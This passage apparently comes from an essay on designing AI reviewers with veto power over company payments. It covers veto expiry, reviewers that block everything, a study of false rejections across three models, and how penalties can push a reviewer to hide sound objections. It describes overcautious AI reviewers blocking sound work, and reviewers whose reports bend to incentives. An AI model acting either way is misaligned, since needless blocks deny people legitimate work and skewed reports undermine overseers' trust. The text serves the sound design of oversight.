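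Expiry clears old vetoes that nobody has a reason to withdraw. Requiring monthly renewal reduces the holder's leverage, but it also makes it more likely that a sound veto will lapse because someone forgot to renew it. If a company has 50 sound vetoes in force and reviewers miss 2% of renewals, one lapses every month on average, so expiry should trigger a new review.

#### A reviewer that blocks everything

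A broken reviewer may reject every payment, or hold payments up by never returning a decision. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) sets a time limit for each review. If the reviewing program finishes without a usable critique, the system records neither a completed review nor an approval. The company could then send the payment to another reviewer.

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) found that replacing the reviewer can greatly reduce false blocks. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 100 difficult mathematics problems and got 52 right. Three models, including Gemini itself, then reviewed the same answers.

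| Reviewer | Correct answers rejected (of 52) | Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | Final answers correct after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (self-review) | 18 | 41 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1 | 27 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 2 | 52 |

Replacing self-review with gpt-oss-20b would avoid 17 false rejections but let 14 more wrong answers through. If 5% of the company's actions were harmful and the same rates applied, self-review would be worth keeping only if a missed harm were more than about 21 times as bad as a false block. The company might reasonably use gpt-oss-20b for supplier payments and self-review for deletions.

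Sixteen of the 100 reviews by gpt-oss-20b were empty or unreadable, and Tanveer counted them as acceptances. This may have lowered both of the model's rejection figures, which weakens the comparison. The company should not count failed reviews of payments as approvals, because a reviewer that crashed would then approve every payment.

The experiment also shows how a veto can make a bad reviewer more harmful. After the 18 false rejections, Gemini kept its correct answer in 15 cases and changed it to a wrong one in the other three. If the rejections had been binding, they would have blocked all 18 correct answers.

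### Why penalties may silence sound objections

Tracking error rates can identify reviewers who object too often only if the company has enough cases. These need to be test cases, because a blocked payment often leaves no evidence of whether it was sound. A reviewer whose true false-block rate is 5% will wrongly object to at least three of 20 sound test payments about 8% of the time, but to at least 12 of 100 only about 0.4% of the time. Twelve wrong objections in 100 are therefore much better grounds for replacing a reviewer than three in 20.

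Penalising the errors is riskier. Let *K* be the reviewer's penalty for a mistaken veto and *R* its reward for a correct one. If it gets nothing for staying silent, objecting is worthwhile for the reviewer only when the probability of harm is above

*K*/(*K* + *R*)

The company wants the reviewer to stop an invoice when the chance of fraud is above 10%. If the penalty for a wrong objection equals the reward for a correct one, the reviewer will object only above 50%. At a 30% chance of fraud it will stay silent, exposing the company to an expected loss of $270 to avoid an expected cost of $70. If there is a penalty but no reward, the reviewer should not object unless it is certain.

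Setting the reward at nine times the penalty would restore the 10% threshold, but this is hard in practice because managers will see more of the reviewer's mistakes than its successes. An honest supplier whose payment is late will complain immediately, while a fraudster whose payment the company stopped will probably disappear.

This can happen even if an AI agent doesn't fear punishment. The company may retrain its reviewers on their past mistakes, or keep the ones with the fewest false blocks. Tanveer didn't test penalties, but his results show that the second policy could favor a reviewer that misses most errors. Llama had the best record on false rejections because it accepted nearly everything, including 46 of the 48 wrong answers.

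The same problem affects human objectors. Haycock notes that improper use of AI in a British planning case may count as unreasonable behaviour and leave the user liable for costs. This risk may discourage people from filing careless objections in large numbers, but it could also deter a resident who has a good point but needs AI to help write it.

It is safer to score the reviewer's predictions separately from its vetoes. One standard score is (*q* − *y*)², where *q* is the predicted probability of harm and *y* is 1 if the action proves harmful and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A reviewer that believes there is a 30% chance of fraud expects a score of 0.21 if it reports 30%, and 0.30 if it reports 0%. It therefore does best by reporting its honest estimate, and the company can apply its own threshold for stopping the payment. To calculate the scores, someone still has to check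 whether a sample of the blocked payments would have caused harm, for instance by phoning the suppliers.
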